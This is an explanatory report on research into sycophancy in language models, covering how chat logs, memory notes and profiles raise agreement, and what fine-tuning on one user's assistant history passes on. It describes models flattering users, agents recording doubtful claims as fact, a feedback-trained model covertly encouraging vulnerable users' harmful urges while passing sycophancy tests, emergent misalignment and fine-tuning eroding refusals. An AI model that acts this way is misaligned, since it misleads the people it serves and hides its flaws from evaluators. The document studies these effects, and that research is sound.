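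The models' explanations were closer to a participant's views when the model could infer the participant's politics. Each model guessed the participant's views, and the participant rated the guess. Claude Sonnet 4 guessed at least somewhat accurately for 45% of participants and GPT 4.1 Mini for 71%. When a conversation allowed a very accurate guess, the explanations were a quarter to half a point closer to the participant's views than when the conversation gave no indication of them.

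Two weeks is short compared with the years in the tenant's log. Jain and colleagues expect more mirroring over a longer period, though they didn't test it. That seems likely for perspective sycophancy, since a longer log gives a model more chances to infer what the user thinks. It is less clear for agreement sycophancy, where unrelated text sometimes increased agreement nearly as much as the user's own text.

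### Profiles and other people's conversations

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta ran a larger experiment with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a persona's doubtful claim. They gave these to 14 models and varied the text before each message.

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the same persona | +6.97 points |
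| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long personal conversation, from the same or a different persona | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| Matching profile, then the long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Matching profile, then the same persona's conversation | +3.53 points |

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when 32,000 tokens of other text separated the profile from the message.

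The effect of another persona's conversation is the most surprising result, because the model can't have been tailoring its answer to this user when the conversation was about somebody else. Personal talk of any kind may make a model more accommodating. The drop in agreement after technical text fits that idea, but the rise that Jain and colleagues found after unrelated text is harder to explain. The two teams used different models, text and measures of agreement, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Together, the results suggest that the subject and tone of a long context matter more than its length.

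How open the user seemed to disagreement mattered more than any of these contexts. With no added context, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the messages that showed little openness to disagreement, but with only 14.0% of those that showed a lot. If the same holds outside the test, the assistant will agree more often in the log of a tenant who writes as though the matter is settled than in the log of one who asks what she might be missing.

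Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, also found that profiles had a stronger effect than conversations. They tested 13 models with a user profile, with passages retrieved from synthetic past conversations, with both, and with neither. On a five-point scale of resistance to sycophancy, the profile lowered scores by about 2.1 points and the retrieved passages by about 0.6. When they reversed the preference recorded in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched to the opposite side, so the models were evidently responding to the profile's content and not just its presence.

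### What memory systems keep

A summary of a conversation can make a model agree with the user more than the conversation itself does. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, traced much of the problem to what the summary leaves out. They built a benchmark called MIST from questions about science, medicine and everyday morality. For each question, they generated a short conversation in which a user voices a mistaken belief that points to a wrong answer. They then asked the model the question, giving it either the plain conversation or the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from that conversation.

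One experiment measured how often a model dropped an answer it got right without any context and chose the user's wrong one. On the moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time with the plain conversation. With notes from three memory systems, the rate was 18.1% for Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. The rates were much lower on the science and medical questions, rising from 1.1% with the conversation to at most 3.7% with notes.

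Memory systems tend to store short statements taken from the user's messages. Suppose the tenant writes that she can stop paying rent whenever a repair is late, and the assistant explains that she has to give notice first. A note that records her belief but not the correction will mislead the assistant in its next reply. Bensal and colleagues tested this by replacing Mem0's notes with a similarly compressed summary of both sides of the conversation. The rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%.

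The results for plain conversations are more relevant to someone with a chat log. When the assistant in the earlier conversation had supported the user's mistake, the model reading that conversation adopted the mistake on 15.5% of the moral questions. The rate was 5.3% when the assistant had pushed back, and 0.9% when the user had also admitted the error. An agreeable reply makes later agreement more likely, so agreement can build up over a long history. The experiment covered only one step, from one conversation to the next question, so it doesn't show how far agreement builds up over several years.

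Other benchmarks report much higher numbers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models stored memories along with questions that deserved an objective answer, and the median model failed on 97.8% of the sycophancy cases. That figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the benchmark used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and it counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was sycophantic.

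Their control experiment is more useful. With the memories switched off, five models still failed about 30% of the time on average. That figure may be too high, because the judge was given the memories in both conditions and could have marked an answer as deferring to a belief the model had never been given. The gap between the two conditions is still large enough to show that the memories caused most of the failures. In a separate check on 50 cases, swapping in memories from an unrelated case lowered failure rates to between 6% and 42%, depending on the model.

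*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in resistance using long dialogue histories. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false factual claims without memory, and between 38 and 44 with it. Models whose internals could be inspected gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

Some assistants now write their own notes. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 1,600 tasks, using two software frameworks for personal agents. In each task, a user made a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three neutral questions in a new chat, so the claim could reach the new chat only through notes the agent had saved. In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right. The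 agent saved this as a preference and later built it into a decluttering guide for the user's client.

The later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% where it hadn't. Agents may be more likely to save claims they would have repeated anyway, but the gap was still 28.4 points in a comparison of runs of the same task.

In 38.8% of runs, the agents also recorded the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by writing down a passing opinion as a settled fact. In 25.0% of runs, they left out that the claim came from the user.

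Newer models do much better on this test. In one of the two frameworks, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. Saving the claim as a note still raised the failure rate from 16.8% to 40.8% across the newest models from four companies. A log that covers several years will contain replies from several generations of models, and the older replies probably show more of this kind of agreement.

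### Evidence that a history can make a model more independent

More information about a user doesn't always make a model more compliant. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, distinguished the warmth of a reply from its substance. They gave nine models questions with and without a short description of an invented user, and a judge compared the two replies. A result of 50% means the description made no difference.

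On requests for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. A personalized reply to the tenant might sympathize with her about the repair, then challenge her framing by asking whether the real problem is that she wants to move out.

The effect reversed in debates, where the model acted as a peer defending a position, and the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70.4% of comparisons. Over ten rounds of argument, the one model tested didn't give up its position significantly more often when it was given only a description of the user, but it did when the objections were based on the user's supposed personal experience.

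Kelley and Riedl also used posts from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, but found no consistent change in whom the models blamed. This conflicts with the 45-point rise in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most obvious difference is that Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models what to do with the description, while Jain and colleagues' memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize. The descriptions also combined randomly chosen traits, such as age, education and personality, and contained nothing a real person had said to an assistant. The conflict strengthens the suspicion that the instruction caused much of the rise, but only an experiment that varies the instruction separately could settle it.

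Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that deference on factual questions is mostly ordinary updating, in which a model revises its answer because of new information in its context. People often assume instead that models defer because training has taught them to seek approval. A good assistant has to update on new information, but this becomes sycophancy when the model gives an unsupported claim more weight than the evidence justifies.

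The experiments tested the idea by adding a statement in favour of a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that models had answered correctly. Models also followed the statement when it came from someone other than the user, and did so more often when the source seemed credible. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's more often than the user's. Telling models that only a private grader, not the user, would see their answers made little difference, which is hard to explain if they were trying to please the user.

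They also found that a model that resists the user's suggestions can reject correct suggestions too. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. It adopted suggestions from sources described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, although half of the suggestions in that test were correct.

This account fits the memory experiments well. A note that presents the tenant's guess about rent law as a fact looks like better evidence than her original message did. The account fits less well with the finding that a stranger's conversation increases agreement, since nothing in that conversation supports the user's claim. The questions Shapira and colleagues used had correct answers. Whether the tenant was wrong to shout at her landlord has no correct answer in the same sense, and a learned habit of seeking approval may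 matter more for questions like that.

### What the user keeps

The assistant's replies are only part of the explanation, because the log isn't a random sample of them. Users abandon some chats, ask for a new reply when they dislike the first, and choose which conversations to save or hand over for training. If they favour agreeable replies even slightly, the saved log will contain a higher proportion of them than the assistant produced.

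The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose 30% of an assistant's replies flatter the user, and to keep things simple, that each chat contains one reply. The user keeps 90% of the flattering chats and 60% of the others. Out of 1,000 chats:

- 300 flatter, and the user keeps 270 of them;
- 700 don't, and the user keeps 420 of them.

The saved log contains 690 chats, of which 270, or 39%, flatter. The assistant behaved the same way throughout, and the whole increase from 30% to 39% came from the user's choices. In general, if a share f of the chats flatter, and the user keeps a share a of those and a share b of the rest, the flattering share of the saved log is

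fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

The percentage depends only on the ratio of a to b. Keeping 45% of the flattering chats and 30% of the others would also give 39%, although the log would be half the size. A weaker preference has a smaller effect. For example, keeping 70% of the flattering chats and 60% of the others gives 33%.

Continuing a chat has a similar effect. If flattering chats contain 50% more replies than the others, they supply 49% of the replies in the saved log instead of 39%. Regenerating replies also increases the share that flatter, even if the user keeps every chat. Suppose the user rejects half of the unflattering replies and accepts each replacement. Of the 350 replacements, 105 are flattering, which raises the total from 300 to 405 out of 1,000, or about 41%.

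The strength of this preference in real life is uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that real users voting between pairs of chatbot replies modestly favoured the more validating one, but voting for a reply is different from deciding to keep a conversation. Outright deletion may be rare. Jain and colleagues let their 38 participants remove any exchange from the study, and only 6 did, removing 14 of roughly 3,400 queries. People in a two-week study may behave differently from someone tidying up years of chats. Still, the figures suggest that most selection happens when users continue a chat, regenerate a reply or pick out conversations for training.

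Users also affect the log by what they don't write. Bensal and colleagues found that when a user explicitly admitted a mistake, the assistant's later agreement with that mistake fell sharply. But a tenant who accepts that she was wrong about the notice period may close the chat without saying so. The log then contains her mistaken claim and a correction she never acknowledged, so a model that reads the conversation later has no evidence that she changed her mind.

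## What training on the assistant's side of the log passes on

Trainers who want to bring back an old assistant, or build a better one, train a model on the assistant turns. The old assistant wrote those turns for one person, often with notes about that person in its context. The new model can learn to respond to anyone, on any subject, the way the old assistant responded to that person.

### From a response to a default

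Suppose the tenant's old assistant had a stored note that she dislikes being contradicted. When she wrote that her landlord was delaying the repair out of spite, the note prompted the assistant to agree. Her export contains the message and the reply but not the note, so training on that pair makes the new model more likely to agree with the message even without the note.

In symbols, the old assistant drew its reply from

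p_old(reply | message, notes)

and training raises

log p_new(reply | message)

The notes have dropped out, so the weights have to account for whatever the notes contributed to the reply.

Leaving the notes in the training examples would solve only part of the problem. To learn to agree only when it reads such a note, a model also needs examples without the note in which the assistant disagrees, and one person's log has few of these. The same user appears in every example, so little in the data distinguishes agreeing with her from agreeing with everyone. Replay data can supply some of the missing examples, since none of it comes with notes about her.

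The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the log. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, 39% of the saved replies flattered the user. A model that fitted that log perfectly would flatter the user in about 39% of its replies to similar messages, even with no profile in its context. Training usually stops short of a perfect fit, so the rate would probably end up between the model's original rate and 39%.

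No controlled study appears to have trained a model on one real user's long assistant history and measured sycophancy. The closest experiments fine-tune models on assistant replies from many real users' chats. Others fine-tune on invented sycophantic answers, which are a good way to test whether sycophancy spreads but a poor imitation of a real log. Reinforcement learning from users' ratings is further from the single-user case because it rewards replies people like instead of copying existing ones. Studies that vary only the context, such as Jain and colleagues', are the furthest because they don't change the model's weights.

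### Warm replies and wrong answers

The closest evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection of ChatGPT logs that users had donated. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

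They compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models did worse on all four kinds of question, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by the warm models |
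|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.24 points |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11 points |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

No question came with a user profile, so these errors reflect a change in the models' default behaviour.

As far as the researchers could tell from checking 50 of them, the rewritten replies had the same facts as the originals, so the warm models weren't simply copying mistakes. One explanation the researchers offer is that people are often less honest in conversation when they are being warm, so a model that learns the tone also learns to avoid contradicting people. If so, someone recreating a companion can't solve the problem by deleting its false statements and keeping all its affectionate ones.

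A control experiment supports the idea that warmth was responsible. The researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on chat logs therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate, and a log from a brisk assistant may do little harm to accuracy.

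The researchers also gave three original models the warmth instructions in a prompt, without training them. Their accuracy also fell, but the drop was smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning barely lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

The amount of data is realistic for one regular user, but the data came from many people and was deliberately balanced across subjects. GPT-4o also made every reply warmer, while a real assistant's warmth varies. On the other hand, a companion's log may be far more intimate than these chats, and its replies may contain errors and flattery.

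### How the habit spreads to new subjects

A model trained on the tenant's log may flatter her about her health even if she mostly asked about housing and the log has few examples of the assistant doing so. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then tested them on other kinds of advice, including finance, security and sports. The models were about as sycophantic on the new subjects as on the ones in the training data.

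Mukherjee and colleagues describe the relation between the two rates as

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject and p_new is the rate on another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For sycophancy, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, which makes the two rates equal.

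The relation held across model families and many training settings. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the rank of the adapter mostly moved a model along the same line. Gentler training therefore reduces sycophancy on new subjects mainly because the model learns less of it on the original subject, and the model would probably also learn less of the voice or format the trainer wanted.

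Unsafe advice spread less evenly. When the researchers trained only the last three layers of a model, unsafe answers to medical questions carried over less to subjects such as home repair, even when the model had learned the medical answers well. The same restriction made little difference to sycophancy.

This is good evidence that a model trained on flattering replies about some subjects will also flatter on others, at least among kinds of advice. It is weaker evidence of how much flattery a model would learn from a real log, because the researchers built their training sets to show the trait, while a real log mixes flattering replies with many ordinary ones.

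Emergent misalignment is the spread of unsafe behaviour from narrow training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes, and the models began giving misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. In later experiments on what they called "weird generalization", they fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it then answered some unrelated questions as though it were the nineteenth century.

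One reading of these results is that a model learns what kind of speaker would write the training text, then answers other questions as that speaker would. A log in which the assistant always takes the tenant's side could teach the model to be partisan or to flatter. But the experiments used narrow, uniform data. Years of recipes, spreadsheets and letters would probably dilute the effect, so the dramatic cases are a poor guide to its size.

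### Measuring a trait before training

Persona vectors offer a way to estimate whether a log will make a model more sycophantic before training on it. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called activations. A persona vector is a direction in which these activations shift when the model shows a particular trait.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, computed a direction for sycophancy in three small open models. They used 450 prompts in which a user describes their background and opinions, then asks a question with two possible answers, A and B. One answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't. The researchers ran the model on each prompt with each answer and averaged the differences in activation:

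v = (1/N) · Σᵢ [a(promptᵢ, agreeing answer) − a(promptᵢ, other answer)]

Everything the two versions have in common cancels out. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half the prompts, so the direction couldn't just represent a preference for one letter.

To check that the direction affects behaviour, they added it to the activations while the models answered 20 open-ended prompts. Another model rated the answers for sycophancy, and the average score rose from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3. OLMo 3's score barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0, although subtracting the direction did lower it.

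The same direction can score a training reply. The software averages the activations over the assistant's tokens, subtracts the average for all the training data, and measures how far the result points along v:

s(x) = (ā(x) − μ) · v / ‖v‖

A high score means the reply activates the sycophancy direction more than the average training example. The score alone doesn't predict what training will change, because the model may already write replies like that. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, therefore compared the score of each training reply with the score of the model's own reply to the same prompt. The average difference predicted how far fine-tuning would shift the trait.

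For example, when the tenant asks about shouting at her landlord, the reply in the log might be "you stood up for yourself", while the model before training on the log would suggest an apology. If the log's replies score higher for sycophancy than the model's own replies across hundreds of such messages, the trainer should expect the model to become more sycophantic. If the scores are equal, training may change little even when the log contains plenty of flattery.

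Personal logs could also produce false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' data, the highest-scoring sets tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun" and to describe named people, while the lowest-scoring ones were dry and factual. An assistant's friendly replies about the tenant's sister might therefore score high without flattering anyone. Yang and colleagues treat the scores as suggestive, not as proof that a dataset causes sycophancy.

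The sycophancy direction seems to exist long before anyone fine-tunes the model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), researchers extracted it from a base model after 210 billion of an eventual 15 trillion training tokens. Adding it to an assistant-trained version of OLMo 3 raised that model's sycophancy score by 16 points. Training on a personal log may therefore only need to strengthen a trait the model already has, which could explain why small datasets have such broad effects.

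### Training on what users approve of

A trainer could use a user's reactions to choose training data, keeping the replies that got a thumbs-up or a thank-you. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained directly for such approval. They used Llama 3 8B, now an old model, and simulated users whose ratings came from other language models. In each round, the model answered, the users rated the answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely.

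In one setting, users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drug use, and some rated the assistant higher when it encouraged the urge. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and behaved normally with everyone else. The model scored no worse on existing sycophancy tests than it had before training. Mixing in safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

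A model that serves many users needs some cue to pick out the susceptible ones, but a personal adapter doesn't, because all its training comes from one user. Williams and colleagues expected user-specific adapters to make the problem worse for this reason, but they didn't test any.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a finished log is milder, since it can copy only tactics the old assistant already used. The difference shrinks if the trainer keeps only the replies the user liked, trains on them, collects new ratings and repeats. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues got similar results with a method of this general kind.

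The problem appeared in a commercial product a few months later. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

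OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the users who tried the update before release had liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Anyone who used ChatGPT heavily that weekend may have some of those replies in their log.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people simply reward flattery, using three datasets in which people had compared replies and chosen the one they preferred. The gap below is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more validating, minus the share in which it was less validating.

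| Source of the judgments | Preferred reply equally validating | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Paid crowdworkers playing the user (HH-RLHF) | 39.6% | +10.6 points |
| Real users of a public comparison site (Chatbot Arena) | 51.8% | +8.6 points |
| Annotators from five countries (Community Alignment) | 69.8% | +1.5 points |

These average gaps are small, and many of them came from cases where agreement was appropriate, such as a user making a valid factual claim. But when users of the public site made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points. The annotators in Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way on such claims, by 2.3 points. The larger gap matters for personal logs because a person deciding which chats about a family quarrel to keep is more like the users of the public site than the annotators.

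Flattery can also come from the instructions given to an automated grader. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading rubrics. One rubric rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each rubric, they trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to score well on it and another copy to score well on a rubric favouring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposing rubrics.

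The researchers chose those 20 values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Another 20 values, picked at random, moved sycophancy in both directions. The effect is modest, but the mistake is easy to make when preparing a personal log. A trainer who asks a model to pick out the "most supportive" replies may get the ones that corrected the user least.

Yang and colleagues give another reason not to blame ratings alone. They tested their three models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, sycophancy was already at least 92% as high as it was after the next stage, which trains on preferences. The preference stage increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

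The increase from imitation was largest on the benchmark for advice and emotional validation, where the models' sycophancy scores rose from 41–53% before any assistant training to 75–84% after supervised fine-tuning. On factual questions where users pushed back against a correct answer, all three models were less sycophantic after imitation than at the start. Most people train on a log by imitation, and these results suggest that a model can learn flattery from the replies alone, without any ratings.

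### Traits of the model that wrote the log

A model trained on GPT-4o's replies picks up GPT-4o's traits as well as information about the user. Part of this is imitation of visible habits, such as praising the question, which can happen between any two models. Yang and colleagues note that developers already train smaller models on replies from leading ones, so some of the sycophancy they measured may have come from another company's preference training.

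A person can see what a model copies by imitation, but not what it picks up through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. One model, the teacher, has a trait such as a fondness for cats and writes unrelated text. Another model, the student, trains on that text and sometimes acquires the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) had the teacher write sequences of three-digit numbers. They removed every output that contained anything else, trained the student on 10,000 of the rest, and asked it for its favourite animal.

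The effect was fragile. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, a student based on Qwen2.5 7B mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers at adapter rank 32, compared with 8.9% without the adapter. The rate was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. When the researchers removed the prompt used in training, the rank-32 rate fell from 50.4% to 12.9%.

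The effect's dependence on LoRA isn't reassuring for hobbyists, because they usually train adapters, often at ranks where Nief and colleagues saw the effect. Because the effect also depends on the prompt, a personal model can look harmless when tested without the system prompt it had in training, then behave differently with it.

For most people with a ChatGPT log, the more important limit is that the teacher and student need to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives an example using ordinary written answers, which resemble a chat log more than number sequences do. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.6 that had learned to count letters in words with 97.6% accuracy. After a student built on the same Qwen model trained on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, its letter-counting accuracy rose by about 17 points.

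A student from a different family, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, learned nothing about counting from a Qwen teacher. It scored 9.5%, while a control student trained on answers from an ordinary Qwen model scored 9.3%. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

Persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, may explain why a shared base model matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that removing the teacher's trait direction from the training data prevented the student from picking up the trait. That direction probably doesn't correspond to the same trait in an unrelated model, so a student with a different base wouldn't learn the trait from it. Even students that share the teacher's base don't always learn the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text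 Optimization* (2026) reports that two Llama 3 students hardly changed, although an automated search could recover the trait from their training data.

The user who rebuilt Luca trained Gemma on GPT-4o's replies, so on this evidence GPT-4o's hidden traits are unlikely to have passed to Gemma, though its visible habits could have. The risk of subliminal learning is greater for someone who chats with an open model such as Qwen and later trains an adapter for that same model on the log. Reading the log and removing bad replies wouldn't reliably prevent it.

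### Loss of refusals

Companies train assistants to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon. Fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data is harmless. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo by Qi and colleagues. According to *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025), that study found that refusals fell by up to 30% after fine-tuning on a few thousand ordinary examples.

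The effect was less consistent in later experiments. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for four small models on harmless data such as school mathematics and science questions. After each pass through the data, they tested every model with 1,840 unsafe requests. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two passes and then declined. By the fifth pass, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been before training, and a 4-billion-parameter model was safer. Only the 1-billion-parameter model was less safe on average.

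Some of the apparent damage was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered unsafe requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these meaningless answers as harmful. A personal model trained on very short replies could cause the same error, so some of the flagged answers are worth reading.

Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But they had made refusals one of six equally common types of conversation in the training data, partly to avoid teaching the models not to refuse. The tenant's log might contain three refusals in three years. Adding examples of refusals to the replay data would be a sensible precaution, but it might not protect other kinds of restraint, such as judgment about what to disclose.

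The danger is much clearer when the log contains harmful replies. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found that harmless data weakened refusals inconsistently, so they mixed 1,000 unsafe exchanges with 19,000 harmless ones. After training on this mixture, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 60.58% of harmful requests, up from 2.69%, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 48.85%, up from 2.50%. Unsafe exchanges make up far less than 5% of most people's logs, but they might reach that share in the log of someone who regularly talked the assistant out of refusing.

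Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also tried repairing the adapters after training. Their method compares a model before and after its original safety training to find the directions in which that training moved the weights. It keeps the part of the adapter that lies along those directions and shrinks the rest. The Llama model then answered 1.73% of harmful requests, while its score for following instructions fell from 82.96% to 79.20%. With an older repair method, SafeLoRA, Gemma answered 4.04% of harmful requests, but Llama still answered 62.12%. A trainer who repairs an adapter this way therefore needs to test its refusals again and check whether it has kept the user's style.

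## What one person's history leaves out, and how retraining widens the gaps

The tenant has asked her assistant about repairs, rent and letters to her landlord dozens of times, but never about insuring her belongings. Her log contains only the questions she chose to ask, so training on it fits the model to the replies she got about repairs but provides no examples about insurance.

Let n(x) be the number of times a kind of question x appears in the log, and ℓ(x) the average loss on the replies to it. The total loss is

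L = Σₓ n(x) · ℓ(x)

For a question she never asked, n(x) is 0, so L is the same whether the model would answer it well or badly. Testing on held-back conversations doesn't reveal the problem, since they don't mention insurance either.

When the log doesn't cover a subject, the model extrapolates from its earlier training and from any habits it picked up from the log, such as sycophancy. Mukherjee and colleagues saw sycophancy spread from one kind of advice to others.

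### Three kinds of blind spot

Some subjects, like the tenant's insurance, never come up. This happens even with subjects a user cares about. Gwern points out that people have learned to work around forgetful chatbots by keeping requests narrow and leaving out key facts about themselves. Replay data can preserve the model's general knowledge of insurance, but it can't supply the fact that the tenant keeps a piano in a damp basement.

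Other questions rest on a false premise that nobody corrected. Suppose the tenant asks how much rent to hold back for a two-month delay, believing that she doesn't have to give notice first. The assistant works out a figure but doesn't tell her that she needs to give notice. A trainer skimming the log would see a clear question and a competent answer. Training on this exchange makes the model more likely to calculate the amount and omit the warning, and every similar exchange adds to the effect.

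The log may also contain good advice that the user ignored or cut short. For example, the assistant's first letter about the repair might ask the landlord for a completion date and mention photographs of the damage. If the tenant types "shorter" and the assistant cuts both, training only on the final turn teaches the model to leave them out. The log doesn't show whether she disagreed with the advice or just wanted fewer words.

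### What people leave out of their messages

A person's conversations with other people also have gaps. *The Logistics Gap*, a blog post, describes fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3-8B on about 32,500 text messages between two people, one copy to write as each person, and then having the copies talk to each other. All five conversations turned into arrangements, talk about sleep or repetition within fifteen turns. In one, the models discussed dinner and then told each other that they were at the door and out by the car. Another began with stress at work and became a contest of compliments.

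The author's explanation is that people text mainly to coordinate, and that close friends and partners argue and have serious conversations in person or by phone. Other hobbyists report similar results. According to *The Logistics Gap*, Edward Donner trained a model on 240,000 messages, and the colleagues it simulated kept rescheduling meetings while the simulated partner kept debating lunch.

The messages are only one possible cause. Donner later got better results by changing the prompts and the data format. Gwern notes that ordinary chatbots also drift into strange recurring themes when they talk to themselves, so some of the repetition may come from connecting two models. *The Logistics Gap* suggests adding emails and essays by the same person, but doesn't test this.

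An assistant's log contains more explanation than a text thread, but the assistant wrote most of it. The tenant may never give her own reasons, such as why she would rather fight for the repair than move out. A longer log doesn't necessarily help. Gwern concedes that passive records soon stop being informative, and a fifth year of repair requests may add little to the first four.

### How well past answers predict new ones

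Researchers have tested this kind of extrapolation with digital twins, which are models meant to answer as a particular person would. Most studies put the person's record in the model's context rather than training the model on it.

The study closest to a personal fine-tune is *Individual Turing Test* (Guo and Metaxas, 2026), a case study that compared fine-tuning with retrieval and memory methods using more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages. No method could pass as the volunteer to people who knew that person, though all did substantially better with strangers. Fine-tuning captured the style of daily chat better, while retrieval and memory did better on personal opinions and preferences.

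A personal adapter can do very well when the test resembles the training data. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) describes adapters trained on fewer than 1,000 examples per user to write that user's next message in a role-playing chat. In a small test with two users, AI judges performed close to chance at telling the imitation from the real message. The test used the same kind of session as the training, so it doesn't show that the adapters could predict what those users think about anything else.

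Surveys allow tests with far more people. In 2024, Park and colleagues built agents from long interviews with about 1,000 people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports the agents' scores on a scale where 1 means an agent matched a person's answers as closely as the person did when asked again. The interview agents scored 0.83 on a general social survey, while agents given only demographic facts scored 0.74. Agents given both interviews and survey answers scored 0.86 on the social survey but only 0.66 on economic games.

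Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions and repeated some of them later. Digital twins, which are models given a person's other answers, predicted the held-back ones with 71.7% accuracy, while people matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. The twins were therefore about 88% as accurate as people, but random guessing scored 59.2%, so they closed only 56% of the gap between guessing and human consistency.

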